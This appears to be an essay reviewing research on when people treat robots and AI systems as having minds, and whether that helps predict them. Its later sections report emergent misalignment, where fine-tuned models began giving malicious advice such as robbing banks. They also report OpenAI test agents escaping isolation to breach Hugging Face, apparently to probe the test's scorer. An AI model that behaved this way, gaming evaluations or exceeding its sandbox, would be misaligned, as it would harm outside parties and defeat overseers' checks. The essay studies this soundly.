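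Terada and Ito's animations suggest that people might look instead for a change of method that keeps the same aim, as when the circle fails to get past the block and jumps over it. They contrast this with behaviour that follows a fixed procedure, which cannot cope with failures or exceptions. A rock-paper-scissors robot that changes its gesture when it is about to lose resembles the circle, while the iCub caught between two keys just repeats a movement without making progress.

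The experiments suggest that people tend to see a deviation as intentional when it serves a goal they recognise, and as a fault when it doesn't. This makes sense if they want to predict what the robot will do next. A robot that cheats to win will probably cheat again when it next falls behind, but supposing that iCub wants to move between two keys adds nothing to the observation that it does.

The wrong note is an exception because it served no goal but did not make iCub seem less intentional. It could still fit the pattern if a deviation only has to leave the robot's goal visible, as a slip in a familiar tune does. The rock-paper-scissors robot that turned a loss into a tie is harder to explain this way. Avoiding defeat is a recognisable goal, but participants still saw less of an agent in that robot than in one that cheated to win. A robot that cheats to lose could also be letting its opponent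 win out of kindness. Perhaps people recognise only the goals they expect in a situation, and in a game they expect players to want to win.

Some of the evidence on mind ratings does not fit either. Asimo's evenly divided answers and the students' computer trouble served no goal, yet both went with higher ratings for mind. People may still have seen a goal in them, since a yes or no always looks like an attempt to answer, and a computer that crashes just before a deadline can easily seem spiteful. Waytz and colleagues also used a different measure. They asked how much of a mind a machine had overall, which people can answer without explaining any particular thing it did. Effectance motivation may lead people to look for a mind even when they can't say what the machine was trying to do.

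A robot's earlier behaviour can also affect whether a change looks intentional. Esposito and colleagues describe research in which people watched robots whose behaviour was too complex for them to work out. The people tended to assume that the robot had intentions, and if its pattern then broke, they took the change as deliberate opposition. The same break in a simpler pattern might have looked like a fault.

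None of these experiments varied only whether a deviation served a goal. Researchers could do this by showing viewers two films of a delivery robot leaving its route and taking the same detour, which ends at a charging point in one film and at a blank wall in the other. If the pattern holds, viewers should say that the robot wanted to recharge in the first film and that it malfunctioned in the second.

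### The same error in a different body

Nico, Nao and iCub all have a head, a face and arms, which may have made their misbehaviour look more deliberate. In a workshop paper from June 2025, Esposito and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet directly compared a humanlike robot with a mechanical-looking one making the same error. They expected people to see more purpose in the humanlike robot's error, and to attribute the mechanical-looking robot's error to its design or to an accident. They expected this partly because of a brain-imaging study in which regions associated with thinking about other minds were more active for more humanlike robots.

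A robot does not need a face for its behaviour to look intentional. Bossema and colleagues built a robotic pillar, and 31 people preferred mental explanations of what it did. The experiment did not include a humanlike robot performing the same movements, so it cannot show how much a face would have added.

*Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, a doctoral dissertation (Zerka, 2023), reports experiments on acts that could have been either deliberate or accidental, performed by humans and by robots with few or many humanlike features. People were at least as ready to see these acts as intentional when a robot performed them as when a human did. This is surprising if people judge intention by how much of a mind they think something has. Zerka's explanation is that people think of a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine.

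A person can knock over a cup because they are tired or distracted. Someone who assumes that a robot does only what it is programmed to do can't explain its behaviour this way, and may conclude that it knocked over the cup "on purpose". But they could mean the programmers' purpose. In that case a high intentionality rating would come from the design stance, and a plain mechanical arm might receive a higher rating than a humanoid, the opposite of what Esposito and colleagues expect.

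Zerka's experiments used ambiguous acts, not obvious malfunctions like iCub's loop. In a more direct test, a humanoid and a plain mechanical arm would play the same wrong note and the same loop on a keyboard. Researchers would also need to ask people whether the robot meant to do it, its programmers did, or nobody did.

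## Whether attributing a mind improves prediction

Premise 4 of the argument is that treating a machine as a rational agent helps only if it acts rationally on beliefs and desires that the user can guess. If this is wrong, users may be able to predict an erratic robot's next action better by attributing a mind to it. Few experiments have tested this. One found that people who think of a thing as having a mind feel better able to predict it, but it did not measure whether their predictions were better.

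### Feeling able to predict

In their last experiment, Waytz and colleagues tested whether anthropomorphism satisfies effectance motivation. Forty-two people watched four short videos. One showed a puppy playing with a larger dog, and another showed Kismet, a robot from MIT, responding emotionally to an experimenter. In the third, Clocky beeped, spun and rolled across the floor. The fourth showed moving geometric shapes like those in Heider and Simmel's film.

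One group anthropomorphised the puppy and Clocky and treated Kismet and the shapes objectively, and the other group did the reverse. The instructions for anthropomorphising something were to "get inside of its mind" and treat it as if it had humanlike traits, emotions and intentions. The objective instructions were to stay detached and think only about behaviour anyone could see. Participants watched each video three times and wrote a short story about it from the assigned perspective, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the thing and how well they felt able to predict its future behaviour.

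The two ratings averaged 5.44 for the shapes, 5.20 for the puppy, 4.61 for Kismet and 3.67 for Clocky. To make the ratings comparable, the experimenters converted them to standard scores, on which 0 is the average for that thing and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The things that participants had anthropomorphised averaged 0.13, and the others −0.13 (F(1, 40) = 4.46, p < .05). This difference would be less than one point on the original scale.

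Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured "perceived efficacy rather than actual efficacy". Participants did not have to predict what Clocky would do next, so the experiment did not measure predictive accuracy. They suggest that anthropomorphism may also increase actual efficacy, because people pay more attention to humanlike computer interfaces, find them more credible and feel less anxious about using them. Paying more attention might well help users learn sooner how a machine behaves, but finding it credible might also lead them to rely on a wrong prediction for longer.

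The ratings are also limited evidence about felt predictability. The published analysis combined predictability with understanding, so it is unclear whether predictability itself rose. The objective instructions, unlike the others, also told participants to think of each thing as "unfamiliar", which alone might have made people feel that they understood it less.

A larger problem is that the objective instructions did not describe the design stance. Someone who takes that stance towards Clocky will ask what an alarm clock on wheels is for, and may work out that it runs away to get its owner out of bed. Participants who thought only about visible movements had no reason to consider its purpose. The experiment therefore compared attributing a mind with describing movements, not with thinking about a design. The experimenters also did not vary how predictably any of the four things behaved,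 so the result may not apply to a machine that keeps surprising its user.

### From a belief and a desire to a forecast

Participants who wrote stories about Clocky already knew what it had done. Datteri points out that explaining an action is easier than predicting one because the action is already known. Someone who has seen a robot vacuum cleaner turn right can assume the turn was rational and look for beliefs and desires that would make it so, but someone trying to predict its next turn has no action to work back from. A person can therefore have a satisfying explanation for everything a robot has done without knowing what it will do next.

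Datteri argues that an observer who has correctly guessed what a robot believes and wants still cannot predict its behaviour without a further assumption about how beliefs and desires lead to action. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner again credits it with a desire to recharge and the beliefs that its battery is low and its dock is in the kitchen, but has left a bin in front of the dock. The table shows what the owner should expect under several of Datteri's assumptions.

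| How the robot's beliefs and desires lead to action | Where it will go | What it will do at the bin |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | No forecast | No forecast |
| It does the most rational thing | To the kitchen | Look for a way past, or wait and save its charge |
| It does the least rational thing | Away from the kitchen | It will probably not get there |
| It turns towards the room where it believes the dock is | To the kitchen | No forecast |
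| It follows the same rule, but turns round once and stops if something blocks its way | To the kitchen | Turn round once and stop |

Assuming that the robot is rational doesn't settle what it will do at the bin, because it makes sense to wait if the owner will be home soon but to push past if they are on holiday. An observer could use decision theory to choose between these predictions by listing the possible actions, giving each outcome a probability and a value, and picking the action with the best average result. But Datteri notes that Dennett never tied his account to decision theory, and that the observer would still have to decide which actions to list and how to value the outcomes.

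The most precise forecast comes from the last row, which does not mention rationality. Datteri calls such rules law-like. They can also describe faulty reasoning. For example, an observer might suppose that whenever a robot believes both "if it is Friday, it is laundry day" and "it is laundry day", it will conclude that it is Friday. The inference is a fallacy, since laundry day might also fall on a Tuesday, but an observer who knows that the robot reasons this way can predict what it will believe.

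Suppose the vacuum cleaner reaches the bin, turns back to the living room and cleans the rug until its battery dies. If it has only the beliefs and the desire in the example, this is irrational on most accounts of rationality. An owner who still assumes the robot is rational can attribute another belief to it, perhaps that there is a second dock in the living room. They will then expect it to search for that dock, and will be wrong when it keeps cleaning. Another owner might stop assuming rationality but keep the beliefs and desires, and conclude that the robot goes back to work when it wants to recharge and finds its way blocked. This owner will predict its behavior correctly if it does this every time.

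Premise 4 is therefore too strict. Attributing beliefs and desires to an irrational machine can help someone predict it if it is irrational in a regular way and the person has learned the rule. But the second owner learned the rule by watching, as the owner of the slow clock learned how far behind it runs. They could also have stated the rule without mentioning a mind, as "when the battery light is on and something is in front of the dock, the robot cleans."

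The two versions of the rule make different predictions when the robot's information is out of date. If someone takes the bin away while the robot is in the living room, the version that mentions only the bin no longer predicts cleaning. The version about beliefs predicts that the robot will keep cleaning until it discovers that the way is clear. This prediction will be more accurate if the robot stores the positions of obstacles and does not check them again.

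Neither version helps much with a robot that behaves at random. If the vacuum cleaner goes back to work half the times its way is blocked and waits by the bin the other half, in no particular order, both owners will be right half the time. Saying that it can't make up its mind describes this behaviour quite well but doesn't help predict what it will do tonight.

Mistakes about the link between desire and action can also be dangerous. Datteri gives the example of a pedestrian who sees a self-driving car approaching a crossing. The pedestrian may think the car wants to avoid hurting anyone and still not know whether to step out, because they may think that a car does not always act rationally on its desires.

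### Measuring the missing assumption

As Datteri points out, studies of the intentional stance have mostly not measured this link between mental states and action. One scene in the InStance questionnaire shows iCub leaning towards its opponent's cards while the opponent looks away, then sitting back. Participants choose between two explanations, that iCub was trying to cheat or that it lost its balance. A participant who chooses cheating attributes a motive to iCub but does not predict whether it will try again the next time the opponent looks away.

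Datteri also doubts that the mechanical descriptions rule out a mind. In another scene, participants can choose the description that iCub tracked a girl's hand movements, which suggests that something inside the robot represents where her hand is. A participant who chooses this description might think of iCub as a mechanism that contains beliefs.

Other experiments have tried to induce the intentional stance and then looked for its effects. In some, experimenters told participants that either a human or an algorithm controlled a robotic face, then measured whether participants followed its gaze, or how often they looked away from it while thinking. Datteri objects that the experimenters did not check which stance participants had taken. Following a robot's gaze may also be a reflex that requires no opinion about whether the robot is rational.

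Datteri describes a 1995 experiment that tested whether twelve-month-olds expect rational action. The infants repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path to a target. For one group, an obstacle blocked the straight path, so the curve was the sensible route. For the other group, the obstacle stood behind the ball, so the detour served no purpose. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants who had seen the sensible detour were more surprised when the ball curved again than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. They apparently expected it to take the shortest route available, and not just to repeat its earlier path.

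Datteri suggests adapting such tasks for robots. Viewers could watch a vacuum cleaner detour around a bin several times, then predict its path once the bin is gone. Those who expect a straight path would be assuming that the robot acts rationally towards its goal, while those who expect the same curve would be predicting from its past behaviour. The test defines rationality narrowly, as taking the shortest route that avoids obstacles, but participants do have to make a prediction.

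### Do ordinary users have an alternative?

Some researchers defend the intentional stance on practical grounds, arguing that treating artificial agents as if they had intentions is the only workable way for non-experts to understand and predict them in everyday social situations. Hardly any user could follow a conversational robot's program, but everyone has practised interpreting other people since early childhood. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the robot has real intentions, so long as its makers are open about its being a machine.

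Some experiments with simple moving shapes support this argument. In a 2014 study, people watched computer-controlled shapes in a virtual environment and judged what state each was in, such as attacking or fleeing from another shape. They tended to judge correctly and to agree with one another. In a 2016 follow-up, people were more accurate about shapes that adapted their behaviour to their surroundings. Both studies compared people's judgements with the shapes' actual states, whereas the mind ratings collected in most robot experiments cannot be checked in this way. But they tested whether people could recognise what a shape was doing, not whether they could predict what it would do next. The results also fit premise 4 well, because treating the shapes as agents worked best when the shapes acted most rationally.

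Knowing a machine's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators wondered whether one of the program's moves was a mistake, and only later recognised it as a winning move. They knew the program was trying to win, but could explain the move by that aim only once they had seen where it led. Dennett had allowed for this situation, in which a machine is better than the observer at finding the best action.

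People may also assume that a machine has knowledge it lacks. After an accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, some people were surprised to learn that the car "didn't know pedestrians could jaywalk". Human drivers know this, and anyone who assumed that the car did too would have expected it to be ready for jaywalkers.

Two strategies in Datteri's article also count against the claim that users have no alternative. One is the law-like rule that connects beliefs and desires to action without assuming rationality. The other, which Datteri takes from the psychologist J. R. Anderson, assumes rationality without attributing a mind. Anderson called it rational analysis in 1991. The observer decides what the system's goal is, describes the surroundings that the system has information about, and makes a few assumptions about the limits on its computing. The observer then works out the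 best behaviour under those conditions and expects the system to produce it. A thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room warm without wanting to. An owner who expects a vacuum cleaner to cover the floor without going over the same spot ten times may be reasoning in much the same way.

A simple rule can predict behavior better than an assumption of rationality. In a video game described in a 2008 study, mercenaries hunted for enemies on land but stopped when they were in water, where they were easy targets. A player who thought of them as rational fighters would expect them to shoot back or get out. A player who had noticed that they stop fighting in water would know what to expect, while still thinking of them as characters who wanted to win.

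There is less disagreement about malfunctions than the word "only" suggests. The same defenders of the intentional stance think that a mechanical view is good enough for vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, and that seeing a mind in a broken vacuum cleaner is counterproductive. They want designers to help people switch to a mechanical view when a robot malfunctions, for example by having the robot explain whether it had a reason for what it did or suffered a fault. In effect, they accept premise 4 for broken machines.

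They still disagree with Datteri about social robots that work but behave in puzzling ways. The argument from complexity explains well why people would turn to the intentional stance with such robots, but it does not show that their predictions are correct. Someone who has spent a month with one may predict it better from its habits than from its supposed intentions.

### Experiments that ask for forecasts

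To settle such questions, an experimenter has to trace people's predictions to a mental state they attributed to the robot. Thellman and Ziemke explain why testing with a true belief can't do this. If a robot vacuum cleaner's dock is in the kitchen, an owner who predicts that the robot will go there may be thinking only about where the dock is. If somebody has moved the dock to the hall without the robot detecting it, an owner who knows about the move and still says "the kitchen" must be considering the robot's outdated information.

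In such a test, asking where the robot *thinks* the dock is could suggest to people that it thinks. Thellman and Ziemke cite a review of studies with children which found that this kind of wording made no significant difference to the children's success. Adults who doubt that robots have minds might react differently, though. Experimenters can avoid asking questions by recording where people look while they wait for the robot to act.

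In a 2013 experiment that Thellman and Ziemke describe, people watching a robot move shifted their gaze towards its apparent goal before it had carried out the action. This was a kind of prediction, made without anyone asking for it. But it is not always clear which glances are anticipatory, and an observer can also look ahead by following the line of a moving arm, without attributing a goal to the robot.

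Thellman and Ziemke expected the intentional stance to be harder to use with robots than with people. They imagined a busy street with three robots, one that can detect objects behind walls, one that cannot see through glass, and one that sees roughly what a human sees. To predict which of them will step aside for a cyclist behind a parked van, a pedestrian has to remember what each can detect. Thellman and Ziemke suspected that people start from what they can see themselves and then adjust for the robot. People who adjust too little will expect the robot that cannot see through glass to react to things behind a shop window.

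They returned to this problem in 2020 with a study of how people track what a robot perceives. They wrote at the time that no earlier research had tested whether people can predict a robot's behavior from assumptions about how it perceives its surroundings. Datteri counts the study among the few that address the question explicitly.

Forecasts would also show whether the feeling of predictability that Waytz and colleagues found is justified. An experimenter could ask one group to think about what a robot wants and believes, and another to think about what its makers built it to do. Both groups would forecast its next twenty actions and say how confident they were. If the first group were more confident but no more accurate, attributing a mind would have made the robot feel more predictable without improving their predictions. Repeating the test with a robot that acts at random would be especially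 useful, because nobody can forecast its actions better than chance, so any extra confidence would be unjustified.

### When a robot is more useful as a weight

Seeing a robot as an agent might also make people slower to notice what they can do with it. Law, Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this in *Mate or weight?* with a puzzle that required using a small robot as a weight. Participants had two minutes to take some keys out of a box that opened while someone held down a button, but the button was too far away to press while reaching for the keys. The only object on the table heavy enough to hold it down was Cozmo, a toy robot. For some participants, Cozmo was switched off. For others, it blinked, moved its head, introduced itself and announced when half the time had gone. A control group had a pencil holder instead, which was heavy enough once filled with other objects from the table.

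Law and colleagues expected people to take longest to pick up the active robot. They analysed only 13 participants, four or five in each group, and reported their results as Bayes factors, where values above 1 are evidence for a difference and values below 1 are evidence against one. They found weak evidence that people hesitated longer before touching the active robot than the inactive one (a factor of 2.81), and slight evidence that these two groups did not differ in how long they took to finish the puzzle (0.755). The clearest result came from a questionnaire, in which people with the active robot found the task more challenging than people with the pencil holder did (7.8).

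Law and colleagues call the data inconclusive. The groups were small, and participants may also have thought that the experimenters did not want them to handle the robot, even though the rules allowed them to use anything on the table. Four of the nine who had Cozmo in front of them said afterwards that they had not seen a robot in the room, although several of these had used it to hold down the button. Presumably they took it for some other object, in which case seeing it as an agent could not have held them back from using it.

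The experiment measured people's performance, not their predictions, but it suggests how attributing a mind to a machine could mislead someone about it. A person who thinks Cozmo would mind sitting on a button has predicted wrongly and may miss the solution as a result. Law and colleagues mention a similar case from interviews with owners of robot vacuum cleaners, some of whom cleaned the floor themselves on certain days to give the robot a "break". A robot vacuum does need to recharge, but a day off does not improve its cleaning.

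### Suspecting a hidden motive

When a robot seems too generous, people may look for a motive and end up more suspicious. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent’s Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, studied the hidden drawbacks that people imagine when an offer seems too good to be true. They analysed answers from 664 Americans who read a story about looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar area. In the story, someone calls out that there is a free space and, in half of the versions, offers the driver $10 to park there. A picture showed the speaker as one of five robots, ranging from the tabletop robot Jibo to a very lifelike android, or as the man on whom the android was modelled.

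Offering $10 with the parking space made people less likely to park. It also raised their suspicion that the agent had hidden reasons or that something was wrong with the space, from 3.10 to 4.55 on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants explained a robot's offer in their own words, they mentioned its intentions, desires or beliefs more often if it had offered money, and its programming or a fault more often if it had offered only the space. Unexpected behaviour therefore led people towards mental explanations here too. The robots' appearance mattered less than Lebrun and colleagues had predicted, since mental explanations did not become steadily more common as the robots became more humanlike.

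Participants also rated how rational, self-reliant, intelligent and intentional the agent seemed. As a group, they gave slightly lower ratings when the agent offered money (4.14 out of 7, compared with 4.44), even though they attributed more motives to the generous robots. Datteri would expect this result if people can attribute mental states to a robot without assuming that it is rational, but a single scale that combines rationality with intelligence cannot establish that. Some participants also thought that a person was controlling the robot remotely, so it made sense for them to look for a human motive.

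Attributing a mind does not seem to have reassured participants here. They found agents that offered money more disturbing. Their suspicion averaged only a little above the middle of the scale, so many were probably unsure what to expect. Lebrun and colleagues did not ask participants how predictable the robot seemed, or what they thought would happen if they parked.

The two kinds of explanation would lead to different forecasts. A driver who thinks the robot has a programming error should expect the space to be fine and the robot to offer the next car $10 too. A driver who suspects a scheme should expect a catch, such as a fine or a damaged car. The experiment could not show which driver was right because the story ended before anyone parked.

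## Systems whose behaviour was learned rather than specified

The makers of an alarm clock decide what it should do and choose each part for that purpose. The developers of a *language model*, the kind of program that writes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, train it instead of writing rules for its answers. They set up a very large calculation with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and a training procedure changes these numbers until the program produces the kind of text they want. Many *agents* also depend on training because they use a language model to carry out tasks with other software.

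The prediction that a system with learned behaviour will do what it was designed to do is unclear. The "design" could be the program that runs the model, the objective that developers used in training, or their published statement of how the model should behave.

### Three candidates for the design

The program is the easiest to describe. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), it predicts the probability of each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the text is complete. A user who knows this can predict that the same question may get different answers, and has a reason not to treat fluent text as a sign of truth. But the description fits every answer the model could give, so the user can't predict from it which one they will get. Someone who knows the design of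 an electronic die at least knows the odds, but to know a language model's odds they would have to do the whole calculation, which already involved 175 billion parameters in the largest version of GPT-3 (2020).

Even so, a rough idea of the mechanism may make people more careful. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people who knew little about such systems wrote cover letters with a writing assistant. Half read a description of what the assistant does, and half read a description of how it works. Grammatical errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the first group and 11% of those accepted by the second. But nobody had to predict which suggestions would be wrong, so the experiment does not show that knowing the mechanism improves prediction.

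The training objective is the score that the training procedure improves. Developers usually train a chatbot's model first to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Knowing the objective helps a user predict the model's general tendencies. For example, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) note in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that the later training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. A user can therefore expect a plausible answer even to a question that the model cannot answer correctly. But the objective scores only what the model does during training, so two models could earn the same score and still respond differently to a request that training never covered.

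Some developers also publish a statement of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. This is the closest equivalent to the specification of a clock or an airliner. It lets a user predict, for instance, that a chatbot will refuse to help plan a burglary. However, a developer cannot check the model's parameters against the statement the way a clockmaker can check a gear against a drawing. They have to test the trained model on examples, and it may behave differently in situations they did not test.

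Suppose a user types "Add 3913 and 92", an example from Zhou and colleagues. The three designs lead to different predictions:

| What "design" means | What it helps a user predict | What to expect from "Add 3913 and 92" |
|---|---|---|
| The program | That answers will vary | Some text, perhaps different each time |
| The training objective | General tendencies | A confident answer, right or wrong |
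| The developer's statement | Intended conduct | An honest attempt to give the right answer, 4005 |

None of them tells the user whether the model will get this particular sum right.

An agent also contains ordinary software, which carries out the model's requests to open a file or send a message. The design stance works normally for this part. If the software has no way to send email, the user can predict that the agent will not send any. The agent's choice among the available actions depends on the trained model.

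One could reply that the design stance never depended on anyone's intentions. Strasser and Wilby point out in *The AI-Stance* that a person can take it without trying to uncover what the designer intended. A gardener does this with a plant, which had no designer. A user could likewise take a model's function to be whatever training has made it good at. The user could then keep the design stance, but would have to find out what the model is good at, mostly by trying it and generalising from the results.

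### Guessing what else a model can do

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these generalisations. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks on subjects such as law, literature and mathematics.

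For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. An answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not affect what they expected of the model's arithmetic. When people did generalise, they did so in fairly regular ways. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it identified the right one 81% of the time. Its predictions also suggested that people learn more from a wrong answer than from a right one.

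People judge one another's expertise in a similar way, and it usually works because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do advanced calculus can almost certainly do basic calculus. Vafa and colleagues imagined a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has seen it solve the harder problems will trust it with the easier ones and get wrong answers. A weaker model that can only do arithmetic might serve the same user better, because they would soon learn to use it only for arithmetic.

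They also found real examples. Meta's Llama-2 model gave the correct position for a footballer after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle about her teammate.

Vafa and colleagues also compared how well eight models' successes matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, did best when the researchers gave right and wrong answers equal weight, but worst when they assumed a user who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure it is right. They concluded that more capable models can give people false confidence.

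The evidence for that reversal is thin. The scores for the cautious user ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and GPT-4 still came first for a user who needed to be 90% sure. The researchers also used their small language model to estimate what people would expect of these eight models, rather than asking people. The cautious user's scores depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and they imply that people would have given each of the eight models roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions.

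Zhou and colleagues asked whether people's ideas of difficulty are a better guide. They tested 32 models from three families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. They rated each task from 0 to 100 by how often they expected an average person to fail it. The models generally got fewer answers right as the tasks became harder for people, so a user who expects more errors on harder tasks will usually be right.

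But almost no level of difficulty was low enough to be safe. The main exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on the easier science questions, though it had improved on its predecessor mainly in medium and hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe how this confuses users. Someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will trust it to add 3913 and 92. If it gets that sum wrong, typing "3913 + 92 =" may produce the right answer.

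When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, people accepted many wrong ones, so checking the answers did not solve the problem. These mistakes were few enough for checking to be reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. The later models had also largely stopped declining to answer, so users rarely had that warning.

### Do newer models still surprise people?

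These two studies describe models that developers have since replaced. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use tools, such as a calculator, or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and acknowledged that such models might behave differently. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to foresee.

Some apparent mistakes by language models were faults in the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed ambiguous and wrongly marked questions from existing tests, then checked every remaining error by hand. Bad questions had caused most of the errors on most of the original tests, but almost every leading model still made genuine mistakes on almost every test, including tests of simple tasks.

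People and models also find different things difficult. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared them on word puzzles. More than 80% of human solvers found "loll" and "illicit", but models missed each of these words 98.3% of the time. The models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the two comparisons used different units. Errors that many models share are not random, so someone who studied them could learn to expect trouble with words that have doubled consonants, while someone who relied on their own sense of what is easy would not expect it.

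A small change to a request can also affect whether a model follows it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure, under which a model gets credit only if it succeeds on every version of a request in a set of slightly different versions. On requests with a word limit, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on the stricter measure, while a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. A user who has seen GPT-5 keep to a word limit once can therefore be fairly confident that it will do so again, but would have much less reason for confidence after one success from Qwen3-32B.

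A model's own difficulty ratings may be a poor guide to which tasks it will get wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. The red herring reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on questions that a model solved at least half the time without it. The models also rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 10. These ratings identified the very hardest questions but otherwise had little relation to which questions the models answered correctly. The red herring reduced accuracy most on the questions the models had rated easiest.

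All four studies measured models' errors, not people's expectations of those errors. They show that someone who generalises as people did in 2024 would still make mistakes in predicting the models. But users have had time to learn since then, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change as they understood the models better.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case in which training produced behaviour that looked deliberately harmful, unlike a wrong sum, which is a failed attempt at something the developers wanted. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already finished its ordinary training, on 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for programming help with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the request had not asked for.

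A model trained to write insecure code learned to do so, as expected, but it also began to give malicious advice and behave deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training a model to do one narrow undesirable thing makes it misbehave much more widely.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained GPT-4o further on bad car advice alone, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, whereas the original GPT-4o had suggested freelance work. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way.

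None of the three designs would have led a user to expect this. The program picked tokens just as before. The training rewarded bad advice about cars and had nothing to do with robbing banks. OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to recommend crime, so the behaviour was outside its developer's specification as well as unexpected.

The effect surprised researchers too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. Wang and colleagues think it is surprising because people would describe the training as "producing insecure code" but the result as "being generally evil", which are very different ideas.

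Someone might have predicted the models' behaviour better by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training examples. An assistant that hands over unsafe code without a warning seems malicious, but one that writes the same code for a lesson on security does not. The results fit this idea. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code.

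Wang and colleagues also found evidence for it inside the model. After the harmful training, a pattern of internal activity that they labelled a "toxic persona" became stronger. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made such answers rarer. Predicting behaviour from a character is closer to Datteri's mentalistic design stance than to the intentional stance, because it doesn't assume that the model is rational.

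Li and colleagues reject the idea that these models have acquired an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representations. After training, closer questions tended to get more malicious answers. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such trend. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance from advice to code, roughly halved the effect on average.

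On this account, an observer with the right information can still predict behaviour that nobody specified. Single answers are probably harder to predict than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best-performing part of each model. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so it could help a developer before training but not someone typing questions into a chatbot.

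A user who knows that a model is misaligned still cannot predict its next answer. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated questions. The other answers did not count as misaligned, so a user could talk to such a model for a while without noticing anything wrong.

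It is also hard to predict which training will have this effect. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence behind humanlike descriptions of models, describes training a model on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences. About 6% of the model's coherent answers were then misaligned, compared with 4% in another team's study of training on insecure code. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the effect depends on a model's size and on how well aligned it was beforehand, and one earlier study found no effect in Qwen3-32B. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggest that details as minor as the length of the training answers can determine how quickly a model returns to normal.

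Some critics doubt that these findings matter outside the laboratory. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that real training never uses such narrow data, and that experimenters should mix in ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues' results partly support the critics. The models they trained on human-written text became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Most chatbot users will therefore probably never encounter the effect. It matters more to companies that retrain a model for their own purposes and assume that only the behaviour they train will change.

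### A purpose inferred afterwards

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

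METR thus explained the intrusion by its apparent purpose, as someone taking the intentional stance would. Such an explanation helps predict some of what the agent would do next. An agent that wanted the answers would have no reason to continue once it had them, while one that wanted to understand the scoring might look for information about it elsewhere.

But METR already knew what the agents had done when it inferred their purpose, and, as Datteri points out, explaining an action is easier than predicting it. The purpose also doesn't explain why about 500 agents did not take part, or predict which ones would join next time. A reader of the report may feel that the agents are now more predictable, but this is only felt predictability until somebody tests a forecast based on the explanation.

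### Does AI need a stance of its own?

Strasser and Wilby think that neither the design stance nor the intentional stance suits such systems. In a 2023 chapter, they proposed a fourth, the *AI-stance*, for artificial systems that take part in social interactions with people. It depends on a distinction between *instrumental rationality*, which means choosing good ways to reach a given goal, and *reflective rationality*, which means choosing, evaluating and reconsidering the goals themselves. Someone who takes the AI-stance treats the machine as fully rational about means but assumes that it cannot reason about ends, which come from its designers or its user.

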